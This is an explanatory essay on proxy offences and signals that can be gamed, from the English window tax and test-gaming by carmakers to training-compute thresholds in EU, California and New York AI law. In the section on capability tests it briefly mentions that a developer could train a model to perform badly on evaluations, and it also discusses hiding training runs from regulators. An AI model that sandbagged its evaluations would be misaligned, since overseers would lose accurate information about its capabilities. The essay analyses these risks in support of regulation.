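The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reject most proxy crimes. They hold that only people who deserve punishment should receive it, and that neither ease of proof nor crime prevention can justify punishing somebody who has done no wrong. Bystranowski and Mungan report that Alexander and Ferzan accept some rules, such as speed limits, that help people who cannot judge a risk for themselves. Even then, Alexander and Ferzan think the accused should have the right to show that their conduct was harmless.

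Michael Moore, another legal philosopher whom Bystranowski and Mungan discuss, argues that if the proxy makes guilt practically certain, the prosecutor can use it as evidence of the real crime and needs no separate offence. If it does not, the offence is a way around the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jeremy Bentham had earlier made a similar point about English law, which once made it a felony for a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child because concealment suggested infanticide. Bentham thought Parliament created such offences because it did not trust juries to draw the inference themselves.

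The efficiency argument does not answer this objection. It justifies burdening innocent people if the benefits are larger, while Alexander and Ferzan deny that benefits to others can justify the punishment at all. A better reply is that some of these people may have done something wrong. If citizens have a duty to help the state collect taxes and trace stolen money, then a depositor who deliberately defeats a reporting rule has broken that duty, even if the money is clean. The rejection of proxy crimes is incomplete without an account of whether citizens owe the state this duty and how far it extends. The reply works better for structuring, which requires an intention to avoid the report, than for owning a crowbar.

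The objection is also weaker when people know about the rule, because breaking it is then a choice. Many people have never heard of the structuring law, so the objection applies more strongly to it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors must still prove that the depositor meant to avoid the report.

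A proxy offence also works better when innocent people can easily avoid committing it. An honest depositor can pay in the whole $27,000 and let the bank file its report, which is little trouble for the depositor. An electrician cannot so easily give up tools that a burglar might also use. In *Benton v. United States*, the police had found a sledgehammer, an axe, a hacksaw and other tools in the defendant's car. The appeal court reversed his conviction because such tools have too many lawful uses to support a presumption of criminal intent.

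Low penalties reduce the injustice of each mistake. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to declare $357,144 he was taking abroad to repay a lawful debt. The Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine. Structuring cases have sometimes ended more harshly. The tax authority used to seize whole bank accounts, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most seizures in its sample involved legally obtained money. Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

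A right to rebut answers the objection most directly, and it brings the offence close to a rebuttable presumption. Bystranowski and Mungan propose letting defendants avoid conviction by proving that they had no part in the underlying crime. An official who accepts a gift goes free under an ordinary bribery law if nobody produces evidence of a favour in return. Under a gift ban with this defence, the official is convicted unless they produce evidence that there was no favour, so the burden of finding evidence moves to the person who can get it most easily.

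Bystranowski and Mungan argue that even a defence that defendants must prove beyond reasonable doubt is usually better than none, because some innocent people could meet that standard and few guilty ones could. A lower standard protects more innocent people but lets more guilty ones escape. A depositor with invoices and tax returns could often prove that the money came from a lawful source, but that is no defence to structuring. Such a defence helps much less where innocent people keep no records or must prove that something never happened.

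## When the signal can be changed without changing the act

A depositor who splits $27,000 into three deposits changes what the bank reports without changing where the money came from. The rule that sets a proxy charge equal to the average harm rate is based on the assumption that a party can lower its proxy only by doing less of the harmful activity. If the party can also tamper with the record, the regulator should charge less.

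### Genuine and cosmetic cuts

Suppose a party has a harm rate of k and pays t on every unit of the proxy that the regulator records. A *genuine* cut of r units reduces both the record and the harm, and costs the party br²/2, as before. A *cosmetic* cut of z units reduces only the record, for example because the party has altered a meter, and costs it wz²/2. The number w measures how hard the signal is to fake. Either kind of cut saves t per unit, so the party makes both until one more unit of each would cost it t:

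r = t/b and z = t/w.

Society avoids harm of k for each genuine unit and gains nothing from the cosmetic ones, but it bears the cost of both. The net gain is

kt/b − t²/2b − t²/2w,

which is largest when

**t = k × w/(w + b).**

At this charge the gain is k²/2b × w/(w + b), so the possibility of faking shrinks the best charge and the attainable gain by the same factor, w/(w + b). The best charge is again Diamond's weighted average, with cosmetic cuts assigned a harm rate of zero.

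The table applies the formula to a party with k equal to 2 and b equal to 1. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Cost of faking, w | Best charge | Genuine cut | Cosmetic cut | Net gain | Net gain if the charge stays at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faking impossible | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4 |

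The best charge is three-quarters of the harm when w is 3 and half of it when w is 1. When w is 1, a regulator that ignored faking and charged 2 would lose the whole gain. It would not see the mistake in its records, because the recorded proxy would fall by four units instead of two, making the policy look twice as successful as one that used the best charge.

The factor w/(w + b) is also the share of the recorded cut that is genuine. A regulator that does not know b or w can therefore estimate the factor by inspecting a sample of parties and comparing their real cuts with their recorded ones. The exact formula depends on both costs rising with the square of the cut. Faking often has a fixed cost instead, such as the cost of writing software, and then a slight increase in a small charge may take faking from none to a great deal.

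### Giving manipulable data less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, reach a similar conclusion about estimates. They study a decision-maker who tries to match a decision to a hidden characteristic, such as a search engine that ranks websites by quality using text the owners can alter. The more weight the search engine gives the text, the more the owners alter it. This destroys information because some owners are better at it than others. If every owner inflated a site's score by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount.

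In one example, the data reveal the characteristic perfectly as long as nobody has a reason to tamper, so the past correlation suggests giving the data a weight of 1. Once people respond to the rule, that weight is too high. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the relationship and adjusting the rule ends up at about 0.68, where the weight matches the relationship in the data collected under that rule. The best weight is lower, at about 0.59, because a small reduction from 0.68 hardly worsens the use of the existing data but noticeably reduces tampering, which improves the data.

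With the weight at 0.59, the improved data would justify raising it to about 0.74, so the decision-maker has to resist using them fully. This is the same commitment problem as paying for inspections that are certain to find nothing. It may be impossible to solve in a competitive market, because a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully.

Under their formula, if ignoring the data gives an average squared error of 1, a weight of 0.68 reduces it to 0.32 and a weight of 0.59 reduces it to 0.29. A weight of 1 does no better than ignoring the data, even after a correction for the average amount of tampering. Most of the improvement therefore comes from taking tampering into account at all. Commitment adds only a little more here, although Frankel and Kartik find that it can add much more under other assumptions.

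The rule of giving the signal less weight than the past correlation suggests has an exception. If tampering is mild and the worst parties do most of it, as when sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews, the ratings bunch together, so a given gap in ratings reflects a larger gap in quality. The best weight can then exceed 1.

Frankel and Kartik count only the accuracy of the decision and leave out what people spend on tampering. In the formula for cosmetic cuts, the parties are identical, so the only loss is their wasted effort. A regulator may well have both reasons to rely less on the signal.

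These results make Goodhart's law more precise by showing how much value a measure loses when it becomes a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control, an idea popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In both models the loss is gradual and depends on the stakes attached to the measure and how easily people can alter it. A signal with w equal to 3 still allows three-quarters of the original gain, as long as the regulator lowers the charge.

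### Thresholds and the English window tax

England introduced a tax on windows in 1696 to tax wealth. Collectors of an earlier hearth tax had to enter homes to count the hearths, but window tax collectors could count windows from the street. From 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer owed no window tax, while a house with 10 to 14 owed sixpence for every window, so the tenth window added 60 pence to the bill. The rate per window rose again at 15 and at 20.

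For *The Window Tax*, Schwab and Oates (2014) collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 493 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. The table shows the share of houses with each number of windows around the three thresholds.

| Threshold | Two windows below | One window below | At the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 windows | 4.3% | 18.9% | 4.3% |
| 15 windows | 6.1% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
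| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in different counties, so the samples are not strictly comparable, but local building habits are unlikely to explain a peak one window below the new threshold.

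Blocking a window changed the measure of a household's wealth without changing the wealth itself, but it left people living in dark rooms with little fresh air. A doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could spare. Schwab and Oates simulated 1,000 households and estimated that the loss, on top of the tax itself, was 13.6% of revenue. For households that stopped at a threshold, the loss was 62.2% of the tax they paid. These estimates assume that a tax of sixpence doubled the price of a window, and the evidence for that is indirect.

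A threshold causes bunching because crossing it triggers the full charge at once. Suppose that b is 1 and w is 3, and a regulator charges 6 to any party whose recorded proxy exceeds 100 units. For a party that starts at 104, the cheapest way to reach 100 is to cut three genuine units and one cosmetic unit, at a total cost of 6, which equals the charge. Parties that start between 100 and 104 therefore all reduce their records to 100, and those above 104 pay the 6 and change nothing. If the regulator instead charged 1.5 for every recorded unit, each party would lower its record by 2 wherever it started, so the charge would not cause bunching at any number.

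A charge of 1.5 only on the units above 100 would be an intermediate case. Parties that start between 100 and 102 would stop at 100, so some bunching would remain. Income-tax brackets work this way, since each higher rate applies only to the income above its threshold.

Structuring bank deposits to stay under a reporting threshold is the same response, and AI developers near a compute threshold have a similar incentive. OSHA's unpredictable inspection cutoffs avoided the problem, but a regulator that imposes a duty or a tax can rarely keep the threshold secret.

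### Ecuadorian firms and their costs

Ecuador's tax authority gained a new signal of firms' sales when it began adding up reports from their customers, banks and other sources. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than these sources showed, asking them to amend old returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the firms' returns before and after the notices. Firms that received no notice rarely amended their returns, so the changes were almost certainly a response to the notices. The tax years were already over, so firms could change only their paperwork.

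Between 11% and 19% of the notified firms amended their returns, depending on the year. In the two rounds where the notice included the authority's figure for the firm's revenue, firms that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy, and many matched the figure exactly. In the round where the notice omitted the figure, they raised declared revenue by only 36 cents per dollar.

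The firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit rose by only 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy. For a firm with a discrepancy of $100,000, that is $3,700 of extra taxable profit and less than $800 of extra tax. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which outsiders find hard to verify.

Some of these costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues argue that firms hiding revenue also have a reason to hide costs, since a small firm with a plausible profit margin attracts less attention. They reject honest error as the main explanation, partly because 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue. Either way, the authority could not tell real costs from invented ones without a full audit, the expense the new signal was supposed to avoid. Profit is revenue minus costs, so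 a reliable signal of revenue does little to establish profit if firms can report whatever costs they like.

### European fuel-economy tests

In 2007 the European Union announced a standard for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which it phased in between 2012 and 2015. Many countries also began to base car taxes on emissions. The standard and the taxes both relied on a laboratory test in which a driver takes a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared the test ratings with fuel-card records from 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, who entered their odometer reading each time they filled up.

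The oldest models in the data used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and models released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the measured improvement since the policy began was false. The carmakers paid the test laboratories, and they taped over seams, removed wing mirrors and over-inflated tyres, none of which the rules clearly prohibited.

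The policy covered every carmaker, so Reynaert and Sallee had no unregulated group for comparison, and their evidence that regulation caused the gap depends heavily on timing. The drivers also mostly used company cars. But the rise holds up in many checks. Controlling for the model, the distance driven and the month, the gap still grew by about 41 percentage points by 2014, and by 34 points after also controlling for the car's age. It grew for all ten of the largest brands in the data. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) reports that this fuel-card company's data represent the Dutch fleet well and can be verified against on-board meters.

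As the gap between test and road grew, it did not vary more from one car model to another. By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, the ratings therefore probably remained about as useful for comparing new cars, while becoming a poor measure of progress. A regulator that knew the average gap could have corrected for much of it. If 65% of the cuts were false, the formula for cosmetic cuts would give a charge of only about 35% of the harm, though this is a rough translation because the policy was a standard, not a charge.

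In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming saved carmakers money and lowered car prices. Buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing cars based on false ratings, so they had little reason to complain. The loss falls on people harmed by the emissions, and Reynaert and Sallee estimate it at $1.2 billion a year for 2010 to 2014.

The EU introduced a stricter test in 2017, and new cars now record their own fuel use. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) uses these records for about 8 million cars. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that conventional cars still show a 20% gap between real-world and official emissions. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports a far larger gap for plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. They averaged 145 grams of carbon dioxide per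 kilometre against an official 24 grams, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport and Environment. Part of that gap comes from an official assumption about how often people drive on the battery, so it cannot all be attributed to cheating.

### Why higher penalties can increase concealment

Money spent on hiding an act produces nothing and usually makes enforcement more expensive. A bribe is a partial exception because somebody else receives the money, though bribes do their own damage. Sanchirico (2006) points out in *Detection Avoidance* that a higher penalty discourages the violation but encourages anyone who still commits it to spend more on covering it up.

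Suppose a site faces a 10% chance of inspection and a penalty of 10, and can buy a device for 0.6 that halves its chance of being caught. The device would save only 0.5, so the site does not buy it. If the regulator doubles the penalty to 20, the device saves 1 and is worth buying. A violator's expected loss rises from 1 to 1.6, of which 0.6 is the price of the device and 1 is penalties. Sites that gain between 1 and 1.6 from the violation start to comply. Those that gain more keep violating, face the same expected penalty as before, and waste 0.6 each on the device.

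This is another reason to doubt that a regulator can save money by using huge fines and very few inspections. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, credits Arun Malik with showing in 1990 that the largest possible fine may not be best when offenders can pay to avoid detection.

### Making a signal harder to fake

Random checks of the act itself can deter faking. As with self-reported emissions, a party stops faking once the expected penalty for each hidden unit is at least the charge. With a charge of 2 and a penalty of 10 per unit, checking 20% of parties would restore the full gain of 2 in the earlier table. This is better than lowering the charge if each check costs less than 2.5 when w is 3, or less than 5 when w is 1.

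Such checks work less well if the party can evade them. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen, which developed software to evade emissions tests when its new engine could not meet American limits. In the paper's model, a fault appears in a firm at a random time, and only the firm knows about it. The firm can report the fault and help pay for the repair, or spend money to evade an audit.

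If spending on evasion makes an audit useless, Wang and colleagues find that the best policy is to share the repair cost with firms that report faults. The firm's share starts low and rises over time until it equals the cost of evasion. An audit then follows after a random delay, and if it finds nothing, the cycle starts again. If a repair costs 10 and evasion costs 4, for example, the firm's share should never exceed 4, because the firm would evade rather than pay more. Fixed audit dates are better only if evasion is costly and imperfect and the firm cannot afford the repair alone. The model assumes that faults are bad luck, so it leaves out the risk that subsidised repairs make firms careless.

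Adding independent signals also helps. A party that must alter two meters by the same amount to make a cosmetic cut look real bears the cost of faking both readings. If b and each meter's w equal 1, a second meter raises the best charge from half of the harm to two-thirds, and a third raises it to three-quarters. The benefit disappears if one trick can change every meter's reading. In Ecuador, a second signal would have had to measure costs, since more evidence about revenue would have left the same gap.

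Stanley recommends punishing concealment itself when inspectors can easily recognise it in the offenders they catch, and banning or taxing devices that have no other use. For the site facing a penalty of 20, the device would not be worth buying if having it carried an additional penalty of 8, provided an inspector who finds the violation also finds the device. The window tax had a similar rule from 1747, when anyone who reopened a blocked window without telling the surveyor began to owe 20 shillings, 20 to 40 times the tax on a window. Schwab and Oates think the reforms of that year reduced evasion considerably, but people could still block their windows permanently.

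Sanchirico is more sceptical, because a penalty for concealment gives offenders a reason to hide the concealment too. His objection applies more to a shredded document than to a reopened window, which anyone could see from the street. It does not arise in Stanley's result, which assumes that society can observe how much a captured offender spent on hiding. Where nobody can observe this spending, Sanchirico prefers investigations that exploit people's limited ability to keep a false story straight and to trust their accomplices, such as questioning colleagues separately.

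### A test of robustness

**A signal is robust when altering it costs a party more than the charge or penalty it would avoid.** For example, if faking costs a constant 1.2 per unit, the signal is robust to any charge below 1.2, but a higher charge leads the party to fake as much as it can. If the harm rate is 2, the regulator then does best to charge just under 1.2, which secures 84% of the full gain when b is 1. Where the first few units cost almost nothing to fake, as in the formula for cosmetic cuts, any charge leads to some faking, which the regulator has to accept.

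Whether a signal passes the test depends on the expected penalty a violator avoids by altering it, as well as on the signal itself. Under targeted inspection, a violator among the 100 sites avoids an expected penalty of 1. If every flag instead counted as proof and brought the full penalty of 10, the violator would avoid an expected penalty of 8, because the signal flags 80% of violators. A signal that costs 3 to alter is therefore robust under targeted inspection but not when flags count as proof.

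Raising the fine does not deter a violation if a site can hide it completely by altering the signal, at a cost below what it gains from the violation. If the site gains 1 and hiding costs 0.6, it keeps 0.4 however large the fine is. The regulator has to raise the cost of hiding above the gain from the act, which is why the cost of hiding an AI training run matters so much for any agreement to limit training.

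## Training compute as a proxy for AI risk

Laws on advanced AI rely on a chain of proxies. The harm a model does depends on its capabilities and how people use it. Both are hard to establish, so regulators infer a model's capabilities from its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. If they doubt the developer's figure, they have to infer the compute from the chips the developer used and the electricity they drew. Each substitution makes observation easier but adds some error. The hidden act here is building or releasing a model that could do serious harm, and the signal is training compute.

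### How to count training compute

Most AI training consists of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate the total number of operations, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, as Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At full speed, 5,300 of these chips would need about ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. In practice, chips are sometimes idle until data arrives. If they averaged 40% of full speed, finishing the run in the same time would take about 13,000 chips.

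The architecture method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its data comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it. This gives

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.**

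Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the model's reported training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For a model of this size, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

Small errors in these estimates matter little. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in notable training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a 20% error equals roughly seven weeks of growth. The choice of which operations to count matters more. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the long initial run on a large body of data, and not *fine-tuning*, which adapts the model afterwards. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that measuring again after each round would be a burden because many companies may fine-tune the same model.

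The laws count more than pre-training compute. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, while California's and New York's laws include fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The EU also limits the burden of repeated measurement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

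### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter mainly because a regulator can use it early and cheaply. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute before they start. A regulator can then require precautions against theft before the model exists. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares most universities and small firms without the need for a special exemption. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about prices.

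They also consider compute hard to manipulate. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model, so the cut is largely genuine. But a developer near the threshold has a reason to stop just short of it, and Rahman finds that developers could avoid compute thresholds altogether, though doing so has drawbacks.

The link from compute to risk has three steps. More compute lowers a model's *loss*, which measures the error in its predictions. A lower loss usually means greater capability, and greater capability usually means greater risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation at each step is 0.8, that the relationships are linear, and that their errors are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk.

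Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it to decide which models the developer and the regulator should examine more closely, not to measure harm. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. If the tests showed that a model was harmless, the developer could drop any precautions it had taken in the meantime. A false alarm would lead to an unneeded evaluation and some delay. Missing a dangerous model below the compute threshold is a more serious error, because the model would not be selected for examination.

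### What crossing each line triggers

Three laws now use such a threshold. The table summarises their main duties.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Legal effect | Rebuttable presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities | The model is a "frontier model" | The model is a "frontier model" |
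| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Publish a transparency report on release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish a transparency report on release, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No such tier | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | As in California, plus file a disclosure statement and contribute to the regulator's costs |

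European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk* unless its provider shows otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text current to 27 July 2026). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. It can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. This may be difficult, because a test that fails to find a dangerous capability does not prove that the model lacks it.

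The EU also has a lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has lighter duties, such as complying with copyright law. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the data set. This power resembles inspecting some sites that the signal did not flag, which a regulator needs to do when a signal misses too many violators. The rules for evaluating models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

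In California, compute alone triggers fairly light duties. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the transparency report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with revenues above $500 million must also explain how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They choose their own methods, and according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

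New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that could incur it. The fine alone would not deter a company that gained more than that by ignoring a duty, even if it were certain to be caught.

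An earlier American rule, Executive Order 14110, was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because specialised biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suited such models, because data quality matters more to their capabilities, there was little research on how they improve with compute, and a threshold that low could cover many developers.

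### How well compute tracks capability

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. A capability that needed 10^26 operations will then need

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years later, and just over a month after that it will fall below the European line. Chips also become cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as many operations every 2.1 years, the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips, the cost of the final run falls from $70 million to about $4 million over the same two years. The line at 10^26 no longer catches developers who reach that capability, and there are many more organisations that can afford to do so.

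Compute may still be useful for comparing models of the same age after a loss of this kind. If developers have similar methods at any given time, the one that uses more compute will usually have the more capable model. Similarly, Europe's official fuel-economy ratings could probably still rank new cars after they had become a poor measure of progress.

OpenAI's recent models also cast some doubt on the ranking. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, despite being newer and more capable. Rahman gives Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 as 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would put OpenAI's main model of 2025 above the European threshold but below the one for frontier models in California and New York. The estimate comes from outside the company, and if the true figure were a little over 50% higher, GPT-5 would cross the American threshold.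 A single pair of models is also too few to show how often the ranking fails.

Reinforcement learning is one likely reason for such reversals. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training after pre-training used little compute. In the cases they knew of, it used at most about 14% of the pre-training total, except in one small robotics model. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training would now miss more of what makes a model capable, so the laws are probably right to include later training. But the research relating compute to loss mostly concerns pre-training. Adding the two totals assumes that an operation contributes equally to capability in either kind of training, as a petrol tax treats a gallon as equally harmful in a clean car and a dirty one.

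Counting later training also makes the signal less useful as an early warning, because a developer can keep training an existing model, which may then cross the threshold long after the initial run. Heim and Koessler cite other researchers' estimates that improvements after pre-training can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They expect these improvements to change the ranking of models less than their absolute capabilities, and suggest that regulators might allow a roughly tenfold safety margin.

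Training compute also leaves out *inference*, the running of a finished model. Many recent models solve harder problems if they can work through more intermediate steps before answering, which uses more inference compute but leaves the training total unchanged. A model's total inference compute can easily exceed its training compute, because producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. Inference overtakes training once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This can happen through wide use, long chains of reasoning or both, and each affects how much harm the model could do.

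*Distillation* also weakens the link. A developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so the smaller model benefits from compute that does not appear in its own total. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended definition of a frontier model has no such clause. The EU may capture some of this compute because it counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

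Even a perfect measure of capability would leave the risk uncertain. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, and the balance between them can change. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well institutions can respond. A developer's compute records don't show any of these factors.

### When to move the line

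A fixed threshold can become too broad for one purpose and too narrow for another. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, then made by a handful of companies. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model whose developer had reported exceeding the threshold, and estimates suggested that a few others had too. By April 2026 many more developers were approaching it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a threshold that starts at the frontier will be a sixteenth of the frontier's compute after two years.

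Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to focus on the most advanced models, raising the threshold would restore that focus. If it is to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, since reaching that capability takes less compute each year. A lower threshold would cover more small developers and give the regulator more models to examine. Experience could also justify raising the threshold, for example if tests showed that models just above it were harmless or if society became better at defending itself.

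Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi reported two months later that the Commission had not committed to a change. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended updates each year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

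Heim and Koessler also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. This would keep regulation focused on frontier models without new legislation. But a developer planning a training run near the threshold could not be sure whether the run would exceed it, because the threshold would depend on what competitors had trained by then.

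### Replacing or supplementing the threshold

Hooker, whose criticism Heim and Koessler discuss, argued in 2024 that training compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Evidence since then supports much of that criticism, but it isn't enough reason for a regulator to abandon compute, because each alternative lacks some of the properties that make a first filter useful.

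Tests of a model's capabilities are a much more direct indicator of risk than compute. But they take skill and effort, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the results. A developer could also choose favourable tests or train a model to perform badly on them, and nobody can run the tests before the model exists. In terms of the earlier analysis, a capability test is the inspection, with a substantial cost c, and compute is the signal regulators use to choose which models to inspect. If tests replaced compute, regulators would have to test every model or find another way to choose which ones to test.

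*Effective compute* is meant to adjust for better training methods. In the worked example, the later run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would count as 10^26, because reaching the same capability two years earlier took that many. This would tie the threshold to a fixed level of performance. But regulators would have to agree on how to measure that performance, and checking the figure could require access to a company's secret methods. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but advise against using it in regulation for now.

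Rules can also depend on the developer instead of the model. California and New York do this in part by reserving their strictest duties for companies with revenues above $500 million. New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to check from accounts, but a new company could spend investors' money on an enormous training run before it had any revenue and would then have only the lighter duties.

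In both states, the revenue test supplements the compute threshold. A rule that instead covered all of a large developer's models would avoid the difficulty with GPT-5, because training a model more efficiently would not exempt it. It would still miss a small company that built something dangerous. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need further legislation.

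*Deployed compute*, the amount a developer uses to run its models, would capture some of what training compute leaves out, because it rises with the number of users and with how long the model works on each task. Heim and Koessler suggest a related measure that combines training compute with the number of users, and the EU's criteria for designating a model already include how many users it has. However, deployed compute and user numbers can be measured only once people use the model, which is too late to secure it during training. Heavy use also isn't necessarily dangerous. A popular translation service could use more compute than a model that helps a few people attack computer networks.

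The case for compute is therefore stronger for its use as a first filter than for any particular threshold. Heim and Koessler reply to critics that the first stage has to be cheap and early, and that more precise measures can follow. This is convincing as long as most models that deserve scrutiny are above the threshold, but less so as reinforcement learning, inference compute and distillation produce capable models below it. A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, making the duties just above it very light, and reserving expensive tests for models that a second signal also flags. Developer-level rules and deployed compute could provide that signal because they capture factors that training compute misses.

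### Cloud providers as reporters

All these rules depend on accurate reports of compute, usually from the developer, which knows the figure best and has the most to gain from understating it. Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which could report the same usage independently. Sastry and colleagues list mandatory reporting by both parties among the options for governments. If both reported, a developer that wanted to hide a training run would have to falsify the cloud company's records as well as its own.

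Cloud companies already collect much of the information needed to measure training compute, because they use it to bill their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let a provider work out how much compute a customer had used and whether it was for large-scale training or inference. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to check what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

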